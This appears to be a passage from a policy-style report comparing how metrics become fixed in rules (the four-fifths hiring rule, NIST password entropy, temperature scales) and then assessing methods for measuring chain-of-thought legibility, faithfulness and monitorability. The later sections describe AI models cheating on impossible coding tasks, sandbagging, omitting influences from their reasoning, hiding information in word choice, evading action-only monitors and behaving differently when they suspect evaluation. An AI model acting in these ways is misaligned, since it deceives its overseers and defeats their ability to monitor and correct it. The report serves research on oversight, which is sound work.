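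Now suppose a much larger firm has 10,000 applicants from each group and hires 4,100 from one and 5,000 from the other. The ratio is 0.82, so the firm passes. But the gap of 9 percentage points amounts to 900 jobs, and it is almost 13 times its standard error, so it is practically impossible that chance produced it.

The agencies knew all this. The 1978 legal text in EEOC's *Information on impact* (2010) warns that smaller differences may still count if they are significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and that larger ones may not count if the numbers are small. EEOC's *Questions & Answers*, first issued in 1979, calls the ratio a "rule of thumb" and describes a case much like the small firm's, in which an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. The agencies would take no action on that evidence alone, because with one more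 Black hire and one fewer white hire, the Black selection rate would have been the higher one.

Another of their examples shows that the ratio depends on whether one counts the people who pass or the people who fail. Suppose that rejecting everyone with an arrest record rules out 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of other white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, and their ratio of 0.94 looks harmless. But the rejection rate is two and a half times as high for Hispanic applicants, and the agencies would treat that difference as adverse impact.

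They still preferred the ratio to a test of statistical significance, because such a test will usually miss even a large real difference in a small sample. That was defensible for a first check, because an official who sees a ratio of 0.75 can ask how many people applied, and a false alarm leads to only a few letters.

The rule gave employers a good reason to aim for the ratio and much less reason to find out whether their tests picked good workers, a weakness that a footnote could not fix. A firm that hires 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 47 of 100 from another has a ratio of 0.78. With one more hire from the second group, the ratio reaches 0.8 and the firm can usually avoid an expensive validation study.

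### How the caveats got lost

Computer scientists adopted the rule when they began to work on fairness, and *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how it changed in the process. A 2015 paper defined a data set as having "disparate impact" if the ratio was 0.8 or less. But disparate impact is a whole area of US discrimination law, in which a court chooses a suitable comparison group, looks at statistical tests and hears the employer's justification. According to Watkins et al., courts give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule, and the ratio is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding against an employer.

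They then looked at seven software toolkits that developers use to check AI systems for bias. Six suggested the 80% threshold. One of these, Aequitas, also applied it to other measures, such as the false positive rate, and another wrongly described it as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Two of the products were for finance, where different rules apply. Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold, but Watkins and her colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for one there and then used the 80% from IBM's toolkit instead.

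The 1978 text attached conditions to its number, and these were stated very clearly in 1979. That helped the officials who read them, but not someone who got the number from a piece of software 40 years later without knowing about the conditions.

### New York's Local Law 144

City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) wrote the ratio into law again. It requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tool for bias, and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law drops the most disputed part of the old rule, the minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though someone might use the published ratio as evidence in a lawsuit.

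Many tools give each candidate a score and leave the decision to a recruiter, so there is no selection rate to compare. The city first proposed comparing groups by their average score, then settled on comparing the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a critique named after the law, argues that both versions miss differences elsewhere in the distribution of scores, and demonstrates this with both real recruitment data and invented examples.

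If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the ratio of the two groups' rates is a perfect 1. But if the ten highest scores all belong to men and the employer interviews only the top ten scorers, no woman gets an interview.

That paper came out in February 2023, before the city began enforcing the law on 5 July, but the city kept the metric. Two years later, in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) still listed the impact ratios and the reliability of the data among the issues that other cities should address if they pass similar laws. The two work for an audit firm that sells broader tests than the law requires, so they have an interest in saying so, but the fault in the median can be shown by arithmetic.

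The larger problem was that few employers published anything. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only nineteen audits in the law's first six months. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 legally required notices to job applicants. By early November 2024, researchers had found a total of 116 audits.

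Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from these figures, because the law covers only tools that replace a human decision or weigh heavily in it, and each employer judges for itself whether its tool does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or decided that its tool doesn't count. An employer that has privately seen a bad ratio also has a strong reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it, so the published ratios are probably better than the unpublished ones.

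The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's consumer protection department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations at the same companies, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", the law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations.

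Most of this is a failure of scope and enforcement that a better formula would not have prevented. But it weakens the argument that a rough metric is worth having because it at least makes information public.

### The rule's standing in 2026

The federal guidelines are close to disappearing, for reasons that have little to do with measurement. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (Office of Legal Counsel, 2026) concluded that they are unconstitutional. It objects that employers can be liable for unequal results without likely intent to discriminate, and that this pushes them to take race into account. It also criticizes the validation duties that a low ratio triggers, counting 34 "essential" items of documentation for one type of study.

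OPM, the Office of Personnel Management, has removed references to the guidelines from its federal hiring rules, but the Labor Department's copy was still in the federal code in mid-June. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to take final action in November 2026 and make the withdrawal effective in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent the proposal to the White House for review. Congress has not changed the underlying statute, so private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact cases, and courts may still consult the guidelines' methods.

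The threshold has lasted about 48 years, even though its main faults were in print all that time. Even if the EEOC withdraws it on schedule, that will not change New York's law or the toolkits, which copied the threshold and may well keep using it.

### Passwords and bits

In June 2004 NIST published *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, Special Publication 800-63, to help federal agencies decide how to check who was logging in. An appendix gave a way to estimate how hard a password is to guess, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses. The first character counted for 4 bits, each of the next seven for 2, and each of the next twelve for 1.5. A site could add 6 bits if it required both capital letters and non-letter characters, and up to 6 more if it checked passwords against a large dictionary.

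The password "Passw0rd", with a zero for the "o", has eight characters, which gives 4 + 7 × 2 = 18 bits. The capital and the zero bring it to 24 bits, or about 17 million guesses. The second of the guide's four security levels allowed an online attacker at most a 1 in 16,384 chance of guessing a password over its lifetime. Seventeen million divided by 16,384 is about 1,000, so by this estimate a site could safely allow about 1,000 wrong guesses. But an attacker would try "Passw0rd" long before the thousandth guess.

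The formula gives each character a fixed amount of unpredictability, an idea that goes back to Claude Shannon's work on how predictable English text is. But people choose passwords that are more predictable than the formula implies. When a site requires a capital letter and a number, most people capitalise the first letter and put the number at the end or in place of a letter it resembles. Because of these habits, the rule mostly made passwords slightly harder to remember, rather than 64 times harder to guess as intended.

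NIST admitted in the appendix that it had little data on the passwords people choose, because administrators would not share them. Bill Burr, who wrote the appendix, had asked to see the passwords on NIST's own network and was refused. "Much of what I did I now regret," he told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017.

In December 2009 someone stole about 32 million passwords from RockYou, a company that made games and other applications for social networks, and put them online. Around 290,000 of the accounts used "123456". Under NIST's formula, a six-character password has 14 bits of entropy, so a single guess should open one account in 16,384. Guessing "123456" would have opened about one RockYou account in 110.

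Weir, Aggarwal and colleagues tested the estimate in *Testing Metrics for Password Creation Policies by Attacking Large Sets of Revealed Passwords* (2010). They trained password-cracking programs on one part of the leaked lists and attacked another part, keeping only the passwords that would have satisfied a given policy. They then compared the share cracked after each number of guesses with the share NIST's figures implied. Early guesses succeeded far more often than those figures implied, because so many people choose the same few passwords, while later guesses faced a long tail of unusual passwords that were much harder to crack. They concluded that the estimate was not a valid measure of the security a policy provides. Adjusting the bits per character would not have fixed it, because no single average can describe both the users who choose common passwords and those who choose unusual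 ones.

NIST kept the estimate in its 2011 and 2013 editions and dropped it in 2017. That year it advised sites not to require particular kinds of characters and told them to reject passwords found on lists of common or stolen ones. In 2025 NIST changed its advice against character requirements to a prohibition for anyone who follows the guideline, and it raised the minimum length to 15 characters where a password is the only protection.

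NIST took seven years to act on the evidence, and others took longer. Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan (2022), in *Password Policies of Most Top Websites Fail to Follow Best Practices*, tried to create accounts on 120 of the most popular English-language websites. Twelve years after Weir's test, 45% of the sites still required particular kinds of characters, while 75% accepted some of the most common passwords. The 2022 version of the payment card industry's security standard still required passwords to contain both letters and numbers.

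NIST doesn't deserve all the blame for this, since composition rules were common well before 2004. The guide added a number that appeared to justify them. A security manager who drops these rules today has to explain the change to an auditor with an old checklist, while keeping them inconveniences only the users.

### A scale that everyone knew was wrong

Temperature was once as hard to measure as anything in this report. Hasok Chang, a philosopher and historian of science, describes the difficulty in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A mercury thermometer works only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. Checking that means plotting mercury's volume against temperature, which requires a thermometer already known to be accurate.

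In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault tested thermometers without knowing the true temperature, by checking whether those of the same type agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed by several degrees at high temperatures, so they could not all be right. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them to different densities. This test of reliability couldn't prove that air thermometers were correct, but it was enough to rule out mercury thermometers.

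William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, then defined temperature in terms of the work an ideal heat engine could do, so the definition no longer depended on mercury, air or any other substance. Nobody could build such an engine, but Thomson and James Joule forced real gases through a porous plug and measured how much they cooled. From this they could calculate how far a gas thermometer departed from the theoretical scale.

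They measured the cooling with ordinary thermometers, the instruments they wanted to correct. This circularity does little harm because the correction is small. If a thermometer needs a correction of half a degree, and the readings behind the correction are off by 1%, the remaining error is 0.005 degrees. Physicists could then use the improved thermometer to work out a better correction. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start from a standard they can't fully justify, use it to learn something, and use what they learned to correct the standard.

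By the 1920s physicists had a good theoretical definition of temperature, but the gas thermometers that came closest to it were too awkward for everyday use. In 1927 the international conference on weights and measures adopted a practical scale. It assigned temperatures to a few fixed points, such as the boiling point of sulphur and the freezing points of silver and gold, and specified which instruments and formulas to use between them. The conference recognised the theoretical scale as the real standard and presented the practical one as the best available approximation, open to revision.

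Later editions moved the fixed points as measurements improved.

| Edition | Silver freezes at (°C) | Gold freezes at (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | 960.5 | 1063 |
| 1948 | 960.8 | 1063 |
| 1968 | 961.93 | 1064.43 |
| 1990 | 961.78 | 1064.18 |

The 1968 figures turned out to be slightly too high, and the next edition lowered them. On the 1990 scale, water boils at about 99.974 °C instead of 100 °C.

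In its early years the scale resembled Grader A, the judge of hot sauce whose scores were perfectly consistent but 20 points too high. Two good laboratories could agree on the temperature of a furnace more closely than either could estimate the scale's error. But the physicists had a separate definition of what they were trying to measure, and they have kept comparing the scale with it. Specialists estimate that the 1990 scale differs from true thermodynamic temperature by a few thousandths of a degree near room temperature.

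### When does a metric freeze?

| | Four-fifths rule | NIST's password estimate | Temperature scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did its makers state the error? | Yes, in words | Yes, in words | Yes, and later as a number |
| Who could revise it? | Four agencies jointly | NIST | An international conference with a standing technical committee |
| What did others copy? | The figure 0.8 | The composition rules | Mostly a reference to the scale |
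| Could the measured party game it? | Yes | Yes | No |

The makers of all three metrics acknowledged the metrics' weaknesses, so acknowledgment alone doesn't keep a metric from becoming fixed in rules. It helped that the temperature scale's error was quantified. An engineer who needs a furnace within five degrees can see that an error of one degree doesn't matter, and a laboratory that needs accuracy to a hundredth of a degree knows to be careful. An employer can't judge the size of the error from the phrase "rule of thumb." With a short calculation, the EEOC could have published how often a fair employer of a given size would fail its test, and a toolkit could have shown that figure next to the ratio.

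Having an owner clearly helps, even if the owner is slow to make revisions. The temperature scale went about 20 years between editions, longer than NIST took to revise its password guidance, but the delay did little harm because the errors were small and users knew about them. The four-fifths rule had four owners, who had adopted it together after years of disagreement about what employers should have to do. That history probably gave them a reason to leave it alone.

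I think "copying" is a poor word for what happened with temperature, because a factory that specifies "bake at 200 °C" has copied only a unit, and its thermometer supplier keeps the meaning of that unit up to date. When the 1990 scale arrived, instrument makers revised their tables and the factory didn't have to do anything. A website that demands a capital letter and a number has copied the content of an old rule, so even if NIST publishes a new edition, the website stays the same until someone rewrites its code. This is the main reason the password rules outlasted their authors' support for them, and the same goes for the 0.8 in the toolkits.

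Gaming does a different kind of damage, because it makes a metric worse after people adopt it. People who choose passwords react to the rule, and so do employers, whereas silver freezes at the same temperature whatever the conference decides. The password users weren't trying to cheat. They wanted a password they could remember, and "Passw0rd" was the easiest way to meet the site's requirements. A test on data from before the rule would have missed this, so a metric that people can game has to be tested again once it is in use. That requires access to the data, which for passwords came only through a theft.

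Physicists studying temperature also agreed on what they were trying to measure, an advantage that none of these four conditions covers. Password researchers had a clear target too, the number of guesses an attacker needs, so one good experiment could settle the matter. No such experiment exists for the four-fifths rule, because people who agree on the numbers still disagree about how large a hiring gap is acceptable and what should excuse it.

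Three cases, chosen because their histories are well known and turned out differently, can't show how often immature metrics become fixed once they are written into rules. Nearly all the conditions favored the temperature scale, so its history can't show which one mattered most.

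## How well can the legibility of a model's reasoning be measured today?

Researchers who study the chain of thought measure several different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. They have no single target like the number of guesses needed to crack a password.

The model that compared Reed's and Marsh's job applications is a useful test case. Anyone could follow its reasoning, but it mostly chose whichever application came first, and the order never appeared in that reasoning.

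### Grading readability from 0 to 4

The simplest method is to have another language model grade the text. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, gave five reasoning models hard science questions, competition maths and puzzles, and kept the chains of thought that led to correct answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then scored each text from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage. A legibility score of 0 means gibberish, 2 means that only parts make sense, and 4 means that the person who asked the question could follow all of it. Coverage measures whether the text contains every step that person would need to reach the same answer. The average score is divided by four to give a percentage.

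The score excludes easy problems because a model can solve those without writing anything down, so the text it does write may play no part in reaching the answer. Wrong answers are also excluded, since a model tends to write confused text when a problem is too hard for it, and including them would make the score partly a measure of ability.

The researchers tested the grader by deliberately damaging good chains of thought. When they encoded the text or rewrote it in an invented language, legibility fell to between 0 and 50%. When they deleted steps, coverage fell, but the remaining text often stayed highly legible. They repeated the grading with a smaller Google model and got similar results.

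The five models scored between 97.3% and 99.9% for legibility, and between 95.3% and 99.4% for coverage. Scores this close to the maximum are little use for ranking models, and Emmons and colleagues consider most of the differences negligible. The method is more useful for detecting a loss of legibility, since a model whose reasoning drifted into private shorthand should score much lower. But the researchers tested the grader on kinds of damage to the reasoning that they had thought of, and they warn that the method might overestimate how well people can monitor a model in practice.

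The rubric also contains choices that a committee might want to change. A chain of thought in flawless Chinese scores 0 for legibility if the question was in English, because the rubric assumes the first reader is whoever asked the question. On a multiple-choice question, a model gets full marks for coverage if it writes that it guessed at random. That is fair if it did guess, but a model could write the same thing to hide its real reasoning, so Emmons and colleagues suggest checking that such guesses are rare.

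The hiring model would probably get 4 out of 4 on both scales. Its paragraph about budgets is easy to follow, and a reader who accepted it would choose Reed too. Emmons and colleagues state that their scores don't measure faithfulness.

### Planting an influence

To test whether the hiring model's reasoning leaves out something that influenced its choice, the employer has to change the input and check whether the reasoning cites the change as a factor. Suppose the model is given the same two applications 30 times and chooses Marsh in three of those runs. The employer then adds a remark that the director already likes Marsh, and the model chooses Marsh in 12 of another 30 runs. The reasoning mentions the director in six of those 12, so a simple count gives a disclosure rate of 50%.

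Researchers often measure legibility with exam questions. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) took 150 medical questions and added a sentence that favoured a wrong option, such as a claim that most of the doctor's colleagues would choose it. They checked whether the model's answer changed to that option, and whether a second model that read only the reasoning could tell why.

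The simple count slightly overstates how often the hiring model omitted a real influence. The model chose Marsh in three of 30 runs without any remark, so about three of the 12 choices would probably have happened anyway, and a text that leaves out the director in those runs may be accurate. A more serious limit is that the test covers only influences that somebody thought to plant.

Reasoning text can also be unfaithful in ways that planted influences don't reveal. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes two. A model might need to write the text but use it as scratch space for a computation that the words don't describe. Researchers look for this by altering the text and checking whether the answers get worse, as they should if the words matter. A model might also hide information in its choice of words, in which case replacing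 the text with a paraphrase would make the model's answers worse. No single test catches every kind of unfaithfulness, so a standard that required "a faithfulness score" would have to specify which tests to use.

### Predicting the model's next answer

People usually want an explanation so that they know what to expect next time. Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) measures whether a model's chain of thought helps predict what the model will do next. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used it as their measure of faithfulness.

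A second model, the predictor, sees a question and the first model's answer. It predicts how the first model will answer a similar question, such as one about a patient with the same test results but a higher genetic risk of diabetes. It makes this prediction once without the first model's reasoning and once with it.

NSG = (accuracy with the reasoning − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

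If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the reasoning and 79% with it, it has gained 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, so the NSG is 30%. The hiring model's reasoning would not help the predictor when the employer swapped the applications, because a predictor told that budget experience was decisive would expect Reed to win again.

Randomness in a model's answers lowers the highest NSG it can get. If the model gives its most common answer in only 85% of runs, no predictor can be right more than 85% of the time, and the highest possible NSG in the example falls to 15/30, or 50%. In the three models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues started with, NSG was between 30% and 38%, while the highest possible was between 64% and 73%.

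The choice of predictor also affects the measurement. Lewis-Lim and colleagues avoided the strongest models because these predict so well without the reasoning that they gain less from it. The same chain of thought can therefore look less informative just because the predictor is stronger.

### OpenAI's g-mean² score

The tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI researchers released in December 2025, check whether a monitor can use the reasoning text, not whether the text is true. Some plant an influence, like the remark about the director. Others use maths problems that can only be solved with one of a few known theorems, and the monitor looks for signs that the model used one. In a third group, the researchers know what the model must have done. For example, if its code passes the tests for an impossible coding task, it must have cheated.

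The score is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of cheating runs that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of honest runs that it does not flag. Suppose a monitor reads 1,000 runs from each of two models.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs | 200 | 20 |
| Cheating runs flagged | 160 | 16 |
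| Honest runs flagged by mistake | 40 of 800 | 49 of 980 |
| Accuracy | 92% | 94.7% |
| F1 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| g-mean² | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The monitor catches 80% of the cheating and clears 95% of the honest runs for both models, so multiplying the two rates gives a score of 0.76 for each. On this measure, a monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. Accuracy makes Y look slightly easier to monitor, while F1, a common score that combines the share of cheating caught with the share of flags that are right, makes Y look much harder to monitor. Both differences arise only because Y cheats less often.

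A single score still doesn't show how much cheating a monitor misses and how often it flags honest runs. A monitor that catches 95% of the cheating and wrongly flags a fifth of the honest runs also gets 0.76. If a company's agents cheat once in 10,000 runs, the monitor in the table will raise about 500 false alarms for each run with cheating. The company needs the detection rate, the false alarm rate, and an estimate of how often its own models cheat.

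*Monitoring Monitorability* reports that most leading models at the time were "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable". Monitors that read only the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. The researchers also trained simple models to disguise their reasoning, and the tests detected the disguise, which is good evidence that the tests' scores measure something real.

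Scores for planted influences need adjusting because the model sometimes makes the same choice without the influence. The hiring model chose Marsh in 10% of runs without the remark and 40% of runs with it, so the remark accounts for 30 of the 40 percentage points, or 75%. A monitor should therefore attribute the choice to the remark in at least nine of the 12 runs. A monitor that does so in six runs scores 0.50/0.75, or 0.67.

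Researchers turn this into a final score in different ways. The benchmark MonitorBench uses the figure unchanged, according to *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), so the score is 0.67. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) multiplies that figure by the share of the other runs with the remark in which the monitor does not blame the remark. If the monitor wrongly blamed the remark in one of the 18 runs in which the model chose Reed, the score would be 0.67 × 17/18, or 0.63. The two scores are close here, but a monitor that blamed the remark every time would score 1 by MonitorBench's formula and 0 by the other.

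### Opaque serial depth

Another approach is to estimate how much a model could work out without writing anything down. One such measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest possible chain of computing steps, each depending on the one before, between one readable output and the next.

A standard Transformer with 60 layers has a depth of about 60, because information passes through each layer once before the model has to output a token. A looped model runs information through the same layers several times for each token, so four passes would raise the depth to 240. If the 60-layer model could instead pass its internal state from one token to the next without putting it into words, 1,000 tokens would allow a chain of 60,000 layers.

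An engineer can calculate this from the model's design. The result doesn't depend on a grader, a prompt or a set of test questions, so it should be the most repeatable of these measures, once people agree how to count steps in different kinds of layers.

The calculated opaque depth is only an upper bound. A model with a depth of 240 layers may not use them for anything worth hiding. The calculation also assumes that people can read the tokens. If a model wrote in a private code, it could carry hidden work forward through the text, and its real opaque depth would be far greater than calculated. Relying on the bound therefore also requires a test of legibility. Outsiders would also need details of the model's design, which Davies and Bearman note that companies are reluctant to share.

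### The same models, different verdicts

If these methods measured the same thing, they should at least agree on whether a change made a model better or worse. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested this by accident while studying training that shortens models' reasoning. They applied three such training methods to three small open models (of 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters), which gave them 15 settings to compare with the original models.

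NSG fell significantly in 11 of the 15. One method shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by about 70%, and the model's NSG fell from 38% to about 21%. Monitorability, measured with planted influences and g-mean², mostly held up. The models still acknowledged the influence in much shorter reasoning, except when the training had compressed it very heavily. A company could therefore conclude either that the training had damaged its oversight or that little was wrong, depending on whether it reported only NSG or only g-mean².

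Most of the fall in NSG came from the models' answers becoming less consistent. Across the 15 settings, the change in NSG correlated at 0.87 with the change in consistency, but only at 0.46 with the change in length. In one test about diabetes, the original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient with a diabetic glucose level and no for nearly everyone else, and it gave glucose as the decisive factor in its reasoning. After one kind of training, it also answered yes in about half the runs for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose, and NSG fell from 77% to 12%.

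I think both verdicts are reasonable. A doctor who wants to predict what the model will do with the next patient should worry about the fall, since the explanation no longer helps much with that. But the fall is much less informative for someone who wants to know whether the text accurately describes the model's reasoning, because an explanation can be accurate for one case even if the model behaves inconsistently across cases.

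Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that good evidence for either property doesn't establish the other. In one study, they had models look for security holes in code. In one model, DeepSeek-14B, they found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied identifying a hole. When they suppressed this pattern, the model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is modest evidence that the written step of identifying a hole corresponded to internal activity that affected the verdict.

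A monitor still couldn't make good use of the text. A jury of three OpenAI models rated each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. They could see the code, the reasoning, the model's answer and a reference answer. Their ratings were right 42% of the time, less than the 53% they would have achieved by always answering "correct".

In their other study, a hint from an authority changed some of the models' answers. A monitor correctly distinguished the changed answers from the unchanged ones in a small set of cases, but a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the reasoning may have added nothing. Seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so it remained unknown whether the reasoning was faithful.

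These studies are small, and judging a security analysis is harder than noticing that a model has written "Let's hack". Stronger juries would probably do better, but a jury's accuracy, however high or low, doesn't show whether the reasoning was faithful.

### The reader, the task and the prompt

Legibility scores changed little when Emmons and colleagues switched graders, although both graders came from Google. The other scores are more sensitive to how the grading is set up. Li and colleagues tried two versions of a jury that differed only in their instructions, and neither was much use. The first marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. The second, which was told to quote code as evidence for each part of a claimed security hole, rated almost no analysis correct.

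The task can matter even more. Several training methods, including the one that cut Olmo3-7B's NSG on the diabetes test, had opposite effects on different datasets. On a bank marketing test, one method raised Qwen3-4B's NSG by about 20 points. An average over seven datasets therefore depends heavily on the choice of datasets.

Researchers disagree about whether monitorability should depend on the monitor. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* defines it as a joint property of the model and the monitor. Its example is a model that reasons honestly in French for a monitor that can't read French. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses the same g-mean² score but describes monitorability as intrinsic to the model. The French-reasoning model has low monitorability by OpenAI's definition but could have high monitorability by the other. A committee could choose between the definitions by vote,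 and OpenAI's seems better because nobody has a way to calculate g-mean² without choosing a monitor.

### Checking against the right answer

Researchers can ask people whether they understood a text and use the answers as an approximate ground truth for legibility, though people won't always agree. In Li and colleagues' security study, the kappa between two human experts was 0.56, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The jury's kappa with the human labels was between 0.16 and 0.29. The experts were judging whether the analyses were right, which is harder than judging whether they were readable, so agreement about legibility may well be higher.

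Tests with impossible tasks also have a known answer, because the model can't have passed honestly. With planted influences, the researchers know only the totals. Of the 12 runs in which the hiring model chose Marsh, about nine were due to the remark, but the researchers can't tell which nine because they don't know what the model would have chosen in each run if the employer had said nothing. *Learning to Be Monitored* therefore uses bounds on the monitor's success rate. A monitor that blamed the remark in nine of the runs would get a perfect score even if three of them were the wrong ones.

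Faithfulness has no ground truth yet, because researchers can't read a model's internal computation well enough to compare it with the written reasoning. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, say faithfulness is "operationally hard or impossible to measure" and also think it is too strict a requirement. For example, a model multiplying two long numbers may use 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its written reasoning is then not completely faithful, but any monitor with the same knowledge can follow it.

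That release, from April 2026, also corrected a mistake in OpenAI's own measurements. The original method kept every test question on which the planted influence appeared to have an effect, and marked the monitor down for failing to detect the influence even when the apparent effect was due to chance. For example, suppose the model had a 20% chance of choosing Marsh with or without the director's remark. With 30 runs of each kind, the two observed rates would typically differ by about 10 points, and nearly half the time the remark would appear to make Marsh more likely.

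For each question, the new method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is too large to plausibly be due to chance, and calculates the score from the rest. Using the same runs for both would favour questions where chance had exaggerated the effect. If fewer than 10% of the questions show a usable effect, OpenAI doesn't report a score.

This changed one of the published results. In the *Monitoring Monitorability* test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, monitorability appeared to drop late in a training run. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging by then, and many of its wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, but the drop made it look as if the model might have learned to hide what it was doing. Under the new method, too few usable questions remained after about step 600 of training to report a score.

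The cut-offs also vary between studies. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* excludes cases where the influence changes behaviour less than 5% of the time, while OpenAI uses a different rule.

### Three companies' figures

Companies already publish numbers on their models' reasoning. Davies and Bearman examined what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October 2026. No company had reported all five of the indicators that Davies and Bearman recommend, but each indicator had been reported by at least one company.

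OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all report something about legibility, but they define and test it differently. Google DeepMind reports it in line with the 0 to 4 scale but doesn't test faithfulness systematically in its safety reports. OpenAI and Anthropic test faithfulness in different ways. None of the three tests for all the main kinds of unfaithfulness.

Figures on how often monitors catch bad behaviour have the same problem. OpenAI reports an overall score for when nobody is trying to fool the monitor, and separate scores for when someone is. Anthropic uses a range of tests built around evasion, and Google DeepMind uses a mix of tests, including one based on its own code. A company that reported catching 70% of bad behaviour might therefore have a better monitor than one that reported 90%, if its test was harder.

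Outsiders can't easily resolve this, because repeating the measurements requires the raw chains of thought. METR had access to them in a pilot study under agreed terms, but most researchers have no such access.

### The text is changing too

Measuring a property is harder when it is changing quickly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tracks monitorability when it tests new models before release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

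In one test, AISI measured how much models can do without writing anything down. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The best earlier model managed only problems that would take the student about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving something out of their reasoning when AISI told them to, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. In simulated tests, they more often got past monitors that saw only their actions.

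OpenAI reached a similar conclusion a month earlier. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied the same two abilities, solving problems without a chain of thought and controlling what the chain of thought contains. Models with lower perplexity after their initial training, meaning they were better at predicting text, could do more without a chain of thought. Some changes in architecture also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and training on text written by other models could each increase a model's control over its chain of thought. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

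They call the two abilities "imperfect proxies". A model that can leave things out of its reasoning doesn't necessarily do so. AISI gave models explicit instructions in its test, and has no figures on how often they leave things out in ordinary use. But the ability to work without text removes one of the main reasons for trusting the chain of thought, which was that models needed it to solve hard problems.

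Reassuring results have also become outdated quickly. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' poor control over their reasoning as "good news", and found that this control fell quickly with further training after the initial stage. By November, its researchers reported that such training could increase control. The grading method has a similar weakness, because Emmons and colleagues chose problems hard enough that models had to write out their reasoning, and problems that were hard enough in 2025 may no longer be.

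Perplexity after initial training is a simpler leading indicator. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a blog post by draganover, collects evidence that it is strongly correlated with what a model can later do without a chain of thought. If that continues to hold, a company could estimate part of the loss of legibility before the model is finished. It would still need to test the finished model, since architecture matters too.

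Models may also write differently when they suspect they are being tested. In 96% of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A score from such a test may not describe how the model writes in ordinary use.

### What is nearly ready

Legibility grading is the closest to a usable test method. It has a clear definition, and its results were stable when the grader changed. Before a committee adopted it, researchers would need to compare the grader with a panel of human readers, try graders from several companies, and include enough difficult text to show whether the scale works between 50% and 97%. The committee would also have to decide whether clear reasoning in another language counts as legible.

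The g-mean² formula is ready for tests in which the right answer is known, such as impossible tasks. Its result is meaningful only when reported with the exact monitor, the information it was given, the tasks and both error rates. The adjustments and filters for tests with planted influences are still changing. Opaque serial depth is calculated, so a committee could probably agree on a method soon, but it would need a rule for what counts as a readable step.

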